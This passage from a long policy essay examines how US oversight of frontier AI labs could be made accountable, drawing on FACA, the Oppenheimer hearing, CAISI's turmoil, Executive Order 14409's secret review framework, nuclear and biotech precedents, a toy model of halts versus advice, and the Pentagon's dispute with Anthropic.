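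Such a committee needs a charter, and its membership must be "fairly balanced" in its points of view. It must announce its meetings, normally hold them in public, keep minutes and let people read its papers. It expires after two years unless the government renews it. When a committee that advises the president publishes a report, the president has a year to tell Congress what action he proposes or why he will take none.

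That last rule imposes a duty to respond, and it should apply to the report on AI risks that President Trump has commissioned from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. But it applies only if the council publishes the report, and Congress can do little to a president who misses the deadline.

The council also shows how weak the rule on balance is. Its members include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and the investor Marc Andreessen, according to The Daily Signal. All three have a financial interest in rules on AI. Judges have disagreed about whether courts can enforce the rule, because the Act doesn't define balance.

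The Act's exemptions are wide. Committees may close a meeting to protect military or trade secrets, so the Act would not have opened the 1949 debate on the hydrogen bomb to the public. The CIA's committees are exempt altogether, as are groups made up entirely of government employees, such as CAISI's testers. Environmental and conservative groups sued Vice President Dick Cheney over his energy task force, arguing that industry lobbyists had in effect been members. A federal appeals court ruled in 2005 that an outsider counts as a member only if he has a vote or a veto. The Clayton task force is therefore probably exempt too, even though David Sacks takes part in it.

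### The Oppenheimer hearing

Open meetings help the public, but they don't protect an adviser from officials who dislike the advice. By 1953 Robert Oppenheimer had left the AEC's main advisory committee but was still a consultant with access to secrets. That November William Borden, who had recently run the Joint Committee's staff, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut off Oppenheimer's access while the AEC investigated.

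The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) brought the charges against Oppenheimer, chose the three people who heard them in April and May 1954, and made the final decision. Most of the charges concerned his communist friends and relatives in the 1930s and 1940s, and one concerned his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, disliked him and received FBI reports on Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers. The lawyers had no security clearance, so they had to leave the room when the hearing turned to secret evidence.

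The panel found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The AEC agreed by four votes to one on 29 June, a day before his contract expired. The majority cited his associations and defects of character, and denied that it was punishing him for his views on the bomb. The majority had some evidence, because Oppenheimer admitted lying to security officers during the war about a friend who had sounded him out on behalf of the Soviet Union.

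But the AEC could have let the contract run out. As the physicist Isidor Rabi told the panel, "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him, period." In 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm cancelled the decision because the procedure had been unfair.

The case is a warning for anyone who tests AI models with classified methods. Testers need a clearance to do this work, and American courts rarely question a decision to withdraw one.

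### CAISI's leaders, reports and chain of command

The director of CAISI has even less protection than the AEC's commissioners had. No law sets a term or grounds for dismissal, and the Senate has no vote on the appointment.

The government and the press gave different accounts of how Collin Burns lost the job of CAISI director after four days in April 2026. A Commerce Department official told Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, that the department had decided to go in a different direction while Burns was still completing the formalities. A spokesman praised the scientific leadership of Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the Washington Post reported that the White House removed Burns after realising that he had worked for Anthropic,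 which was then in dispute with the Pentagon. Fall's strong qualifications don't explain why the department dropped someone it had just chosen. When Fall left in July, the administration gave no reason, as NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* noted. The head of NIST, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director.

The June ban on CAISI's public reports was supposed to last only while officials carried out the executive order. The Hindustan Times reported that some officials saw it as a sign that Sean Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing. The White House had already made CAISI take down its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. A White House spokeswoman responded that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI policy and working closely together, without explaining why CAISI had to stop publishing.

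Some findings about cyberattacks have to stay secret, but much of CAISI's published work did not involve such findings. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, pointed out in his letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026) that CAISI had compared Chinese models with American ones and warned businesses about security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. He asked the White House to allow publication "to the extent possible". Officials could ignore the letter without breaking any law. A congressional committee can demand documents with a subpoena, but the president's party controlled the committees.

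CAISI's chain of command then became less clear. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials of the unit, by then called CAISSI, would move to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the unit. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

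In an Associated Press story that ABC News published in November, two former officials said that the White House had asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. The White House did not answer specific questions about the unit, but pointed to the new task force and the president's commitment to American leadership. Some supporters of the change think it could bring CAISSI more attention and money.

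They may be right, given how much UK AISI gained from its link to the prime minister. The greater problem is that the arrangement is informal. If a senator asks Lutnick why CAISSI dropped a finding, he can say the White House decided, and the White House can reply that CAISSI belongs to the Commerce Department. Americans can use the freedom-of-information law to request the department's records, but not those of the president's closest staff. Congress can at least call Cairncross and Kratsios to testify, because both hold posts that need the Senate's approval. A formal transfer to their offices would make it clearer whom to ask.

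### A secret framework for reviewing models

Executive Order 14409 required secrecy for its cyber benchmark, but not for the voluntary framework that explains how a lab submits a model and what happens next. The White House finished the framework by the 1 August 2026 deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Officials then told a handful of companies that they would never publish it but planned a public event to promote it. The officials gave no reason when a reporter asked, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*.

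Adam Thierer, the critic of state ownership, told Semafor that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime", and Conner (2026) uses nearly the same phrase in *The Many Open Questions*. Under such a regime, labs need approval in practice though not in law. Mondaq's *License To Model* describes the framework as voluntary but backed by the threat of immediate export controls. When the Commerce Department used those controls in June, it gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply.

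Secrecy also affects labs unequally. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies have read the framework, while most open-source developers, who let anyone download their models, had no chance to. Groups on the left and the right have asked the government to publish it. Conner notes that outsiders don't know whether the framework stops labs from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the American government could be limiting what UK AISI can test.

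A government can publish its rules without revealing how its tests work. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, cites export controls on encryption, for which the government spent decades publishing the key lengths that would bring a product under the controls while keeping its assessment methods secret. She proposes that it do the same for AI by naming the capabilities that lead to a review. Under her proposal, a lab could release its model once the review period ended unless officials invoked a specific legal power and gave reasons. De Mooy also wants published criteria for choosing the organisations that get early access, which numbered roughly 100 in August. Congress and the public would receive yearly figures on how many models the government had reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided.

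### Why a voluntary system is hard to challenge in court

An American company that objects to a federal decision usually sues under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. A court can cancel an agency's action if it is arbitrary, breaks the law or skips a required procedure. The action must be final, meaning the agency has made up its mind and legal consequences follow. The agency must defend its decision with the reasons and evidence it had at the time.

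A request to hold back a model may meet none of these conditions. The lab is legally free to refuse, so the request has no legal consequences. There may be no written reasons for a judge to examine, and the government can argue that the lab agreed. If the request comes from the president, the Act doesn't apply, because the Supreme Court has ruled that he is not an agency. Under its section 5(c), Executive Order 14409 creates no right that a court can enforce. A lab would therefore struggle to sue if officials kept its model for 50 days instead of 30.

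Anthropic went to court over the Pentagon's labeling it a supply-chain risk, because that was a formal decision with consequences for its contracts. The White House only asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, so OpenAI had no order to challenge. De Mooy thinks labs have probably worked out that resisting is worse for them than complying.

A formal order can also be hard to challenge. The 2018 export-control law exempts decisions made under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act. Anthropic could still have argued in June that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but those cases are harder to win. A statute makes officials easier to challenge only if it lets people take them to court, as the FRONTIER Act would for its emergency orders.

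Courts can sometimes stop informal pressure. In the 1950s, Rhode Island set up a commission to protect young people from unsuitable books. It could not ban anything, and claimed that it only gave advice. But it sent book distributors lists of objectionable titles, with a reminder that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited the distributors to ask what they had done about the titles. One distributor stopped selling the books. Four publishers sued, and in 1963 the Supreme Court held that the commission was running an unconstitutional system of censorship.

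An AI lab would find it harder to do what the publishers did. It would have to persuade a court that releasing a model is a form of free speech, a question that remains unsettled, and prove that officials had threatened it. In 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed a case about federal pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs could not show that the pressure had caused the harm they alleged. A lab also has more to fear from a government that buys its products and controls its exports than the publishers had from Rhode Island.

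### Comparing the models

The table uses the same five tests to compare a directive body that also issued licences, a body with stopping power, an advisory body and the new voluntary review.

| | AEC, 1946–1974 | HFEA | CAISI | Review under Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | President, with the Senate's consent | Health secretary | Commerce Department | President chooses the NSA's director, with the Senate's consent |
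| Removal | Only on grounds set by law | Only on grounds set by law | At any time | At any time |
| Publication | Regular reports to Congress, but weapons work was secret | Annual report and minutes | Stopped in June 2026 | None |
| Judicial review | Yes for reactor licences, very little for weapons | Fresh appeal, then the High Court on points of law | Little to review, since its findings bind nobody | Very difficult |
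| Legislative access | Duty to keep the Joint Committee informed | Annual report to Parliament | No special duty | None in the order |

A body that can refuse permission is the easiest to hold to account for a single decision, because each refusal affects a particular applicant who has every reason to complain. This makes it more answerable for being too strict than for being too lenient. A lab that can't release its model will appeal, but people whom a dangerous model might harm usually don't know that the regulator approved it, and may have no right to sue. People living near nuclear reactors were better able to hold their regulator to account because Congress had given them public hearings.

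A directive body's individual decisions are harder to challenge. A court will seldom order a government to fund a particular line of research, so a scientist whose approach to alignment was not funded would have few grounds to sue. Legislators can still question the body's budget and results. Hastings-Woodhouse lists ways Congress could oversee a national AI project. An inspector general can demand an agency's records and protect whistle-blowers, and the Government Accountability Office audits public spending. The Pentagon's inspector general reports to Congress twice a year, and the public gets a version without classified information within 60 days.

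Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that either office has enough technical expertise to judge AI safety, and suggests a special inspector general like the one who examined American spending in Afghanistan. But inspectors general can lose their jobs too. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen in one night in January 2025, and a judge later found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. Hastings-Woodhouse would also let the project's staff dispute a safety decision anonymously and have someone else argue their case. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already has a three-person panel to hear technical disagreements.

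An advisory body does less damage than a directing one when it is wrong, so it needs fewer checks. The most important check is publication of its advice. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether the testers were mistaken or officials ignored them.

Congress may already have a way to see the NSA's reviews. A 1980 law requires the government to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, the same words Congress used for the AEC. It's unclear whether testing a company's unreleased model counts as an intelligence activity. Congress could remove the doubt by extending the duty to every review of a frontier model, including informal ones. The Joint Committee's record suggests that Congress should also choose some overseers who have no data centres in their districts.

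## What changes when private companies pay for the research and profit from it

In 1964 the American government paid for 67% of the country's research and development, and business paid for 31%. By 2022 the government's share was 18% and the business share was 75%, according to *Long-Term Trends Show Decline in Federally Funded R&D* (2025) from NCSES, the government's statistical agency for science. The government's share fell because companies increased their spending much faster than the government did. Government spending still rose from about $78 billion in 1964 to $148 billion in 2024, both in 2017 prices, according to NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*.

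These totals include development, the work of turning ideas into products, which companies mostly pay for themselves. For research alone, the government still paid 34% in 2022 and business paid 50%, according to NCSES's *Business Sector Funded Half of U.S. Research Performance in 2022*. The government therefore still has plenty of money to steer American science in general.

The state has far less influence over frontier AI research when private companies pay for it. For 2026, Amazon plans capital spending of $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The total is about $740 billion. CAISI has about $15 million this year, which the four companies will spend in under eleven minutes. The comparison is a little unfair, because a body that tests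 models doesn't need to build data centres, and some of the companies' money has nothing to do with frontier research. But Amazon alone plans to spend more than the $194 billion the federal government spent on all research and development in 2024, according to AAU, an association of research universities.

A state that pays for research can influence it without passing a law. It can choose the problem, refuse to renew a grant, or write conditions on safety and publication into a contract. Its staff read the progress reports, so they know roughly how the work is going. American and British agencies used this power to cut funding for research on machine translation and general-purpose robots, but OpenAI and Anthropic have no such grants to lose.

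The state still controls other things that labs need. It issues building permits and visas, buys models, and decides through export rules who abroad may use them. These powers are less precise than a grant. An official who pays for an experiment can ask the researchers to repeat it with better precautions, while one who controls only the building permit can delay the building, which may have nothing to do with what was wrong with the experiment. The state needs a statute or the lab's consent to do anything more precise.

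### Patents and a one-dollar fee

Companies had their own commercial interests even when the government was paying. When Vannevar Bush's wartime agency began hiring them in 1940, its standard contract let the government decide who would own any invention. Several companies refused to sign. Some had worked on a problem for years at their own expense and feared losing the results by signing one small contract. Bush's lawyers then offered an alternative clause, which let a company keep its patents and gave the government a free licence to use them. They kept the stricter clause for atomic research, because Bush and Roosevelt didn't want a private company to own the key patents.

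The Defense Department later made the softer clause its normal practice. In 1961 it was paying for about half of American research and development, according to the *Senate Preliminary Report re Patent Practices of the Dept of Defense* (1961), yet it took only a free licence to the resulting inventions and left exclusive commercial rights to its contractors. The AEC, by contrast, took ownership of most inventions made under its contracts. An agency that funds research can therefore demand a lot from companies or very little.

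DuPont gave up more than any patent clause required. In late 1942 General Groves asked the company to design, build and run the Army's plutonium plants. Its directors had reason to hesitate. A Senate inquiry in the 1930s had examined DuPont's profits from explosives in the First World War, critics had called arms makers "merchants of death", and an accident with plutonium might have ruined the company. DuPont agreed on condition that the government reimburse its costs and cover its losses. It gave up any patents and accepted a fee of one dollar.

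DuPont's fee was one dollar, so the company had nothing to gain from building more than the Army needed. It could afford to take so little because it sold nylon, paint and explosives to other customers. A lab whose only business is frontier AI couldn't work for the same fee, because its investors expect a return.

The Army also benefited from what DuPont's engineers knew about building factories. The engineers gave the first large reactor at Hanford about 500 more fuel channels than the physicists had asked for. In September 1944 an unforeseen by-product of the reaction shut the reactor down, but the extra channels later allowed it to reach full power.

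### American suspicion of ICI

The chemicals company ICI wanted a role in developing atomic energy in Britain. The government kept control of the project in 1941 but chose ICI's research director, Wallace Akers, to run it, and Michael Perrin, also from ICI, as his deputy. When Akers pressed the Americans to share details of their plants, Bush and his colleague James Conant suspected that Britain wanted the information for a nuclear power industry after the war. In January 1943 the Americans began sharing only information that the British could use in the current war.

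Churchill won back much of the cooperation by giving up the commercial benefits. The fourth clause of the Quebec Agreement, which he and Roosevelt signed in August 1943, let the American president decide what industrial or commercial advantages Britain would get after the war. James Chadwick, a university physicist whom the Americans trusted, then replaced Akers as Britain's main link with the project.

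The suspicion had some basis, since the MAUD Committee had written a second report, on uranium as a source of power. But by 1943 the Americans were doing most of the work and needed less British help, so Akers's employer may have been partly a convenient excuse. Even if his requests were entirely about the war, the Americans could easily discount them because of who employed him.

### KMS, a private company with secret physics

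The government saw the laser fusion research at KMS Fusion, a private company, as a threat to national security. In laser fusion, a laser squeezes a pellet of hydrogen fuel until its atoms fuse and release energy. Keith Brueckner, a physicist who had consulted at Los Alamos, developed a version of the idea in the late 1960s, and the entrepreneur Keeve Siegel agreed to pay for the work.

In 1969 the AEC ordered them to stop. Officials thought the method was too similar to the secret design of the hydrogen bomb, according to Scienceline's *The twisted tale of laser fusion* (2015), which is based on a talk by the historian Alex Wellerstein. They also suspected Brueckner of trying to profit from secrets he had learned as a government contractor. The AEC had a competing interest, because its laboratory at Livermore had been working on laser fusion since 1960.

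The AEC did not need to fund the company to do this, because American law treats certain knowledge about nuclear weapons as secret no matter who discovers it. The Federation of American Scientists reported that Bryan Siebert, a former head of the Energy Department's classification office, recalled that some of KMS's technology had been classified this way.

The AEC soon let KMS continue under security rules. In Wellerstein (2008), *Interview of Keith Brueckner*, Brueckner remembered a delay of only a few months and thought the AEC had been strict but fair. Wellerstein noted that relations seemed less friendly in letters from the time. Brueckner's papers suggest that KMS could hire only American citizens who hadn't worked on military lasers, though he didn't remember this. He applied for one of his patents in July 1970 and received it in October 1981.

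Publicity probably hurt KMS more than secrecy did. In 1972 the AEC let John Nuckolls, a Livermore physicist, describe laser fusion at a conference and then in *Nature*. Competitors could now try it too, and KMS lost most of its advantage. In May 1974 KMS became the first group in the United States to produce neutrons, a sign of fusion, with a laser. It had used only private money until then, but it needed much more money to continue. By February 1978 it had received about $22 million from the government, according to *The Participation of KMS Fusion, Inc* (Staats, 1978). By then the Energy Department had assigned its own laboratories to prove that laser fusion could work and had given KMS a supporting role.

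In less than a decade, the government had been KMS's regulator, competitor and customer. It's hard to say how much this hurt KMS, because its approach would have failed anyway. Brueckner's team expected a laser pulse of about one kilojoule to ignite the fuel, and was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. But a national AI project that could also restrict what private labs published would have the same conflict of interest as the AEC.

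### Voluntary rules for genetic engineering

In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared someone might accidentally create a dangerous germ. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, set up an advisory committee and in 1976 issued rules that banned a few experiments and required special laboratories for others.

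Institutions that took NIH money for this research had to follow its rules, and the NIH could punish violations without a court or a new law. In 1981 it took some grants away from Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, who had tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without the necessary approval.

Companies that paid for their own experiments could legally ignore the rules. Congress considered more than a dozen bills to cover everyone but passed none. Drug companies said they would comply, and in 1980 the NIH added a procedure that let them submit their plans voluntarily and keep trade secrets confidential.

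Companies seem to have mostly kept their word, and they had good reasons to. An accident could have revived the bills in Congress or led to lawsuits. Companies would also need the Food and Drug Administration's approval to sell a medicine. Some cities, including Cambridge, Massachusetts, had made the NIH rules legally binding on everyone there.

Complying was also becoming cheaper, because researchers found the risks smaller than they had feared and the NIH relaxed its rules several times from 1978. The companies therefore never had to give up a very valuable product on a committee's advice. AI labs also pay for their own work, but they can expect safety advice to become more expensive to follow as their models become more capable.

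### A simple model of halts and advice

A small model can show when voluntary advice is as good as a binding order. The numbers below are invented, only to illustrate how the parts fit together. Suppose an oversight body examines a piece of research.

- The research is dangerous with probability *p*.
- The body detects a real danger at rate *h*, and raises a false alarm about safe research at rate *f*.
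- Dangerous research causes harm *L* if it continues, and a needless halt costs *C*.
- If the body can only advise, the lab follows a correct warning at rate *a* and a false alarm at rate *b*.

Compared with having no overseer, the two powers are worth:

binding halt = *phL* − (1 − *p*)*fC*

advice = *aphL* − *b*(1 − *p*)*fC*

In both formulas, the first term is the harm avoided and the second is the value lost by stopping safe research. If *p* = 0.1, *h* = 0.8, *f* = 0.2, *L* = 100 and *C* = 10, a binding halt avoids harm worth 8 and loses research worth 1.8, for a net benefit of 6.2.

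Advice can do better than that if the lab is attentive. A lab that follows 90% of correct warnings and only 30% of false alarms avoids 7.2 in harm and loses 0.54 to needless halts, for a net benefit of 6.66. If a reluctant lab follows 40% of correct warnings and 10% of false alarms, the net benefit is only 3.02. The table shows how the net benefit changes if the harm or the loss from a needless halt is larger.

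| | Binding halt | Advice to the attentive lab | Advice to the reluctant lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 6.2 | 6.66 | 3.02 |
| Harm of 1,000 instead of 100 | 78.2 | 71.46 | 31.82 |
| Needless halt costs 50 instead of 10 | −1 | 4.5 | 2.3 |

When the possible harm is very large, even the attentive lab ignores too many correct warnings for advice to be better than a binding power to halt research. With the original numbers, a lab that follows 30% of false alarms must follow more than 84% of correct warnings for advice to be better. If the harm is 1,000, it must follow more than 98%. But when needless halts are expensive, a binding power can be worse than no overseer, and advice to either lab is better.

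### What labs know and what they stand to lose

In the model, advice works well when the lab can tell a correct warning from a false alarm. Labs often can, because their researchers have seen how an AI system behaved throughout training, while outside testers may have had it for a few weeks. DuPont's engineers had this kind of knowledge at Hanford. A body with binding power can also use the lab's knowledge by listening to its objections before issuing an order, but the body then has to judge whether the lab is telling the truth.

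Profit affects what a lab does with its knowledge. With the original numbers, the body issues a warning in 26 of every 100 cases, and the danger is real in 8 of those 26, so the chance of real danger after a warning is about 31%. Stopping would avoid an expected harm of about 31 at an expected loss of about 7, so the public would want the lab to stop. But suppose the lab would suffer only a tenth of the harm, because most of it would fall on strangers, and would bear the whole loss from stopping. By stopping, it would avoid about 3 in expected harm to itself and lose about 7, so it would carry on even if everyone there were careful and honest.

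Competition also discourages a lab from pausing. If its customers leave for a competitor, the lab may lose a lot while the public loses very little. The lab's private cost of stopping can therefore be well above *C*. Fines and legal liability would bring the lab's calculation closer to the public's, though a company can't pay for harm that exceeds its assets.

Labs may also hide more from a body that can stop them, which would lower *h* and make a binding halt less valuable. For the reluctant lab, the halt would still work better than advice as long as the body detected at least about 48% of real dangers. For the attentive lab, the halt was already slightly worse than advice, and it would fall further behind if the lab became less candid.

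The model leaves out politics. In it, every warning leads to an order to halt, but a minister may not want to give that order. If officials acted on only half of the warnings, correct and false alike, the binding power would be worth 3.1, hardly more than the value of advice to the reluctant lab.

### Stock listings and the cost of a halt

Officials have more reason to hesitate as more of the public's savings depend on AI. On 30 October 2026, companies in the Nasdaq 100 stock index lost more than $1 trillion in value, partly because investors worried about AI spending. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, which owns the lab xAI, each spent more on buildings and equipment in the third quarter than their businesses brought in. Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, warned that even minor trouble at these companies would seriously hurt the rest of the market.

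A long halt to frontier research could cause a similar fall. Pension savers would lose money immediately, but nobody could see the disaster that the halt prevented. This makes a power to stop research harder to use, even if no company lobbies against it.

Anthropic and OpenAI may soon add to this pressure by selling shares to the public. Both needed new capital before their expected listings, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, an Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times. If a safety warning delayed a product, shareholders could sell, and executives who own shares would lose money too. But a listing would also help oversight, because American companies with public shares must disclose serious risks to their business. Investors and the public might then learn about problems that a lab would have left out of a voluntary safety report.

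### Staff and advisers with interests in AI

The overseeing body has to recruit from the same small group of experts as the labs. Ordinary federal salaries stop a little below $200,000, and a senior AI researcher can earn several times that at a lab. A tester who hopes to work for OpenAI has a reason to avoid quarreling with it. Hiring from the labs brings in knowledge that the government badly needs, but it can also bring political trouble, as Collin Burns's four days at CAISI show.

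Some officials come from, or leave for, organisations other than AI labs. Transformer reports that in September 2025 UK AISI appointed as its interim director a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. Conrad Stosz, who once led CAISI, went to Transluce, an independent organisation that tests models. But Transluce has worked with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so even an independent tester may depend on labs for access.

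American law makes it a crime for officials to work on a matter that affects their own finances, unless they have an exemption or a waiver. Former officials may never represent a company before the government on a specific case they handled, but they can usually advise the company behind the scenes. The rules therefore deal better with an official who owns shares in a lab than with one who hopes for a job there.

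Investors who advise the president raise a similar problem. David Sacks, who received a waiver in 2025 to work on AI policy at the White House, has blamed calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Jensen Huang, who sits with him on the president's science council, runs a company that sells chips to the labs. The Los Angeles Times reports that Huang told Trump by phone that there had been too much alarm about AI.

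Both men may be right, and people who understand an industry often have money in it. But like Akers in 1943, they give anyone who dislikes their advice a reason to dismiss it. A president could reduce this problem by asking advisers with investments in the industry for technical facts, and asking people without such investments whether to slow the research down.

### A regulator that the industry pays for

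An industry levy could solve a regulator's funding problem. A levy of 0.01% on the $740 billion that four companies plan to invest this year would raise $74 million, nearly five times CAISI's budget.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed such a body in July 2026. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which brokers fund and which writes and enforces rules for them under a federal agency's supervision. Labs would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, but labs would later have to take part before releasing a model in the United States. Days after the proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar one, developed with the Treasury secretary's involvement.

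The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, whose three authors include former AI officials from the NSA and NIST, accepts the basic idea but finds several dangers in it. The closest comparison for labs that pay their own examiners is the credit-rating industry, where the seller of a bond pays the agency that rates it. Those ratings helped destroy public trust during the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA's board must have more public members than industry members, but public members can gradually develop their own interests in the industry.

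The paper proposes separating the money by use. Labs could pay for shared testing equipment, but only neutral funders would pay the people who define what counts as safe. The paper also warns that labs now grant access one release at a time, at their own discretion and under confidentiality agreements. Even a well-funded body would be of little use if it could see only what a lab chose to show it. But a body with access to every lab would hold so many secrets that it would be a prime target for foreign spies.

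Industry can fund a regulator without controlling it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Britain's HFEA both get most of their income from the organisations they license, which have to pay and can't take their fees to a more lenient regulator. A bond issuer, by contrast, can choose another rating agency. Hassabis's body would be more like the rating agencies while participation was voluntary, because a lab could leave after a bad result, and more like the nuclear regulator once participation became compulsory. The early years would therefore be the riskiest, because the body would be choosing its first staff and standards while it depended on the labs' goodwill.

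### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government can still influence labs as a customer. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but the company would not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous lethal weapons. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports that after negotiations broke down in February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had normally used against foreign adversaries. Military contractors then had to cut their commercial ties with Anthropic, which endangered much more of its income than the contract was worth.

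Hegseth relied on two laws, and the courts have disagreed about the result. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that his use of one law was illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of the government. She also found that the Pentagon's assessment rested on a basic misunderstanding of how the technology worked, which Anthropic could have corrected if asked.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld his use of the other law by two votes to one. That law does not require a company to have bad motives, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority cited an agency where Claude had declined to help researchers, and a possible military operation that Anthropic thought would break its terms of use. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply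 Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

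The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own work and its contractors' military work, but does not bar other agencies from using it. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government asked the court on 18 November to refuse, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the court will probably rehear the case because it has reversed three similar rulings since 2018.

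A customer can reasonably refuse to buy a product with restrictions it dislikes, and an army has good reason to worry about software that might refuse an order. But the government went further and used its buying power to try to remove a safeguard. A government could use federal contracts to make labs more careful, but we should expect some to do the opposite.

The dispute also complicates testing. A safety tester may count a model's refusal of a dangerous request as a success, but the appeals court accepted a refusal as evidence that a model was unreliable. A lab that shows its safeguards to one part of the government could therefore lose business with another.

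### The charge of regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, often because it keeps competitors out. Sacks makes a similar charge against Amodei's proposals. According to VandeHei and Allen, he thinks a large lab that sells a single family of models can most easily bear the fixed costs of compliance. A company that makes many small custom models for business customers might have to pay those costs repeatedly.

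Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thinks the leading labs are using safety to build a "moat" that will keep smaller competitors away and reassure investors before the stock listings. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, says in the Los Angeles Times that talk of threats to humanity diverts attention from harms that are already happening, such as the military use of AI to kill people.

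Anthropic replies that it has been asking for regulation for several years, which is some evidence that it didn't take up the cause to help its stock listing. OpenAI points out that it recently paused training of its most advanced models. The labs' main proposals also apply only to very large developers, which weakens the claim that they would crush start-ups. But exempting smaller developers has a drawback, because people can download some smaller models and remove their safeguards, as VandeHei and Allen note.

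Stosz's criticism is harder to answer. He says the labs want to set the terms of their own audits and choose their auditors, and have not asked for more oversight by CAISI, the government agency equipped to do it. His criticism describes the voluntary arrangements that labs have adopted, though it fits OpenAI's position less well, since the company's June blueprint gave CAISI a testing role. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, suspects that the talk of oversight is a way to use up the political will for real limits.

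A lab's leaders can sincerely fear their own models and still prefer rules that suit their company. Outsiders can't measure how much each motive matters, but they can read the rules the leaders propose. Anthropic would lose much of its lead during the waiting period that Amodei proposes if its competitors didn't have to wait too, which is why he wants a law that binds them all. An audit by a firm the lab chose, under standards it helped write, would burden the lab very little and might help it sell shares.

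## Government requests to stop cryptography research, 1977–1981 and 2026

An agency's request can work as advice or as an order, depending on what people expect to happen if they refuse. Around 1980 the NSA asked American academics to show it their papers on cryptography, the mathematics of secret codes, before publication. In 2026, according to press reports, it asked AI labs to pause their cryptography research.

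Modern codes rely on calculations that are easy to do and very hard to reverse. Until the mid-1970s, the NSA and its foreign counterparts did nearly all serious work on codes, and they did it in secret. Then Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for strangers to communicate secretly without first exchanging a key, and a team at MIT soon turned the idea into a working code. Hellman had tried to stay out of the NSA's way, but its staff wouldn't tell him which topics to avoid.

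### A letter and two secrecy orders

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, a member of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society, wrote to the IEEE about its coming symposium on the new codes. He warned that the speakers might be breaking the Arms Export Control Act, which treated codes with military uses as munitions. Meyer gave only his home address, but he worked for the NSA. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the IEEE held the symposium, but that professors presented some of their students' papers to ensure that the presenters would have their universities' legal backing. The government took no action, and a Senate committee concluded that Meyer had acted on his own.

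Meyer's reading of the law had some basis. The export rules covered technical information as well as equipment, and a talk that foreigners could attend might count as an export. Officials applied the rules to open scientific meetings inside the United States, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The Commerce Department used similar reasoning against Anthropic in June 2026.

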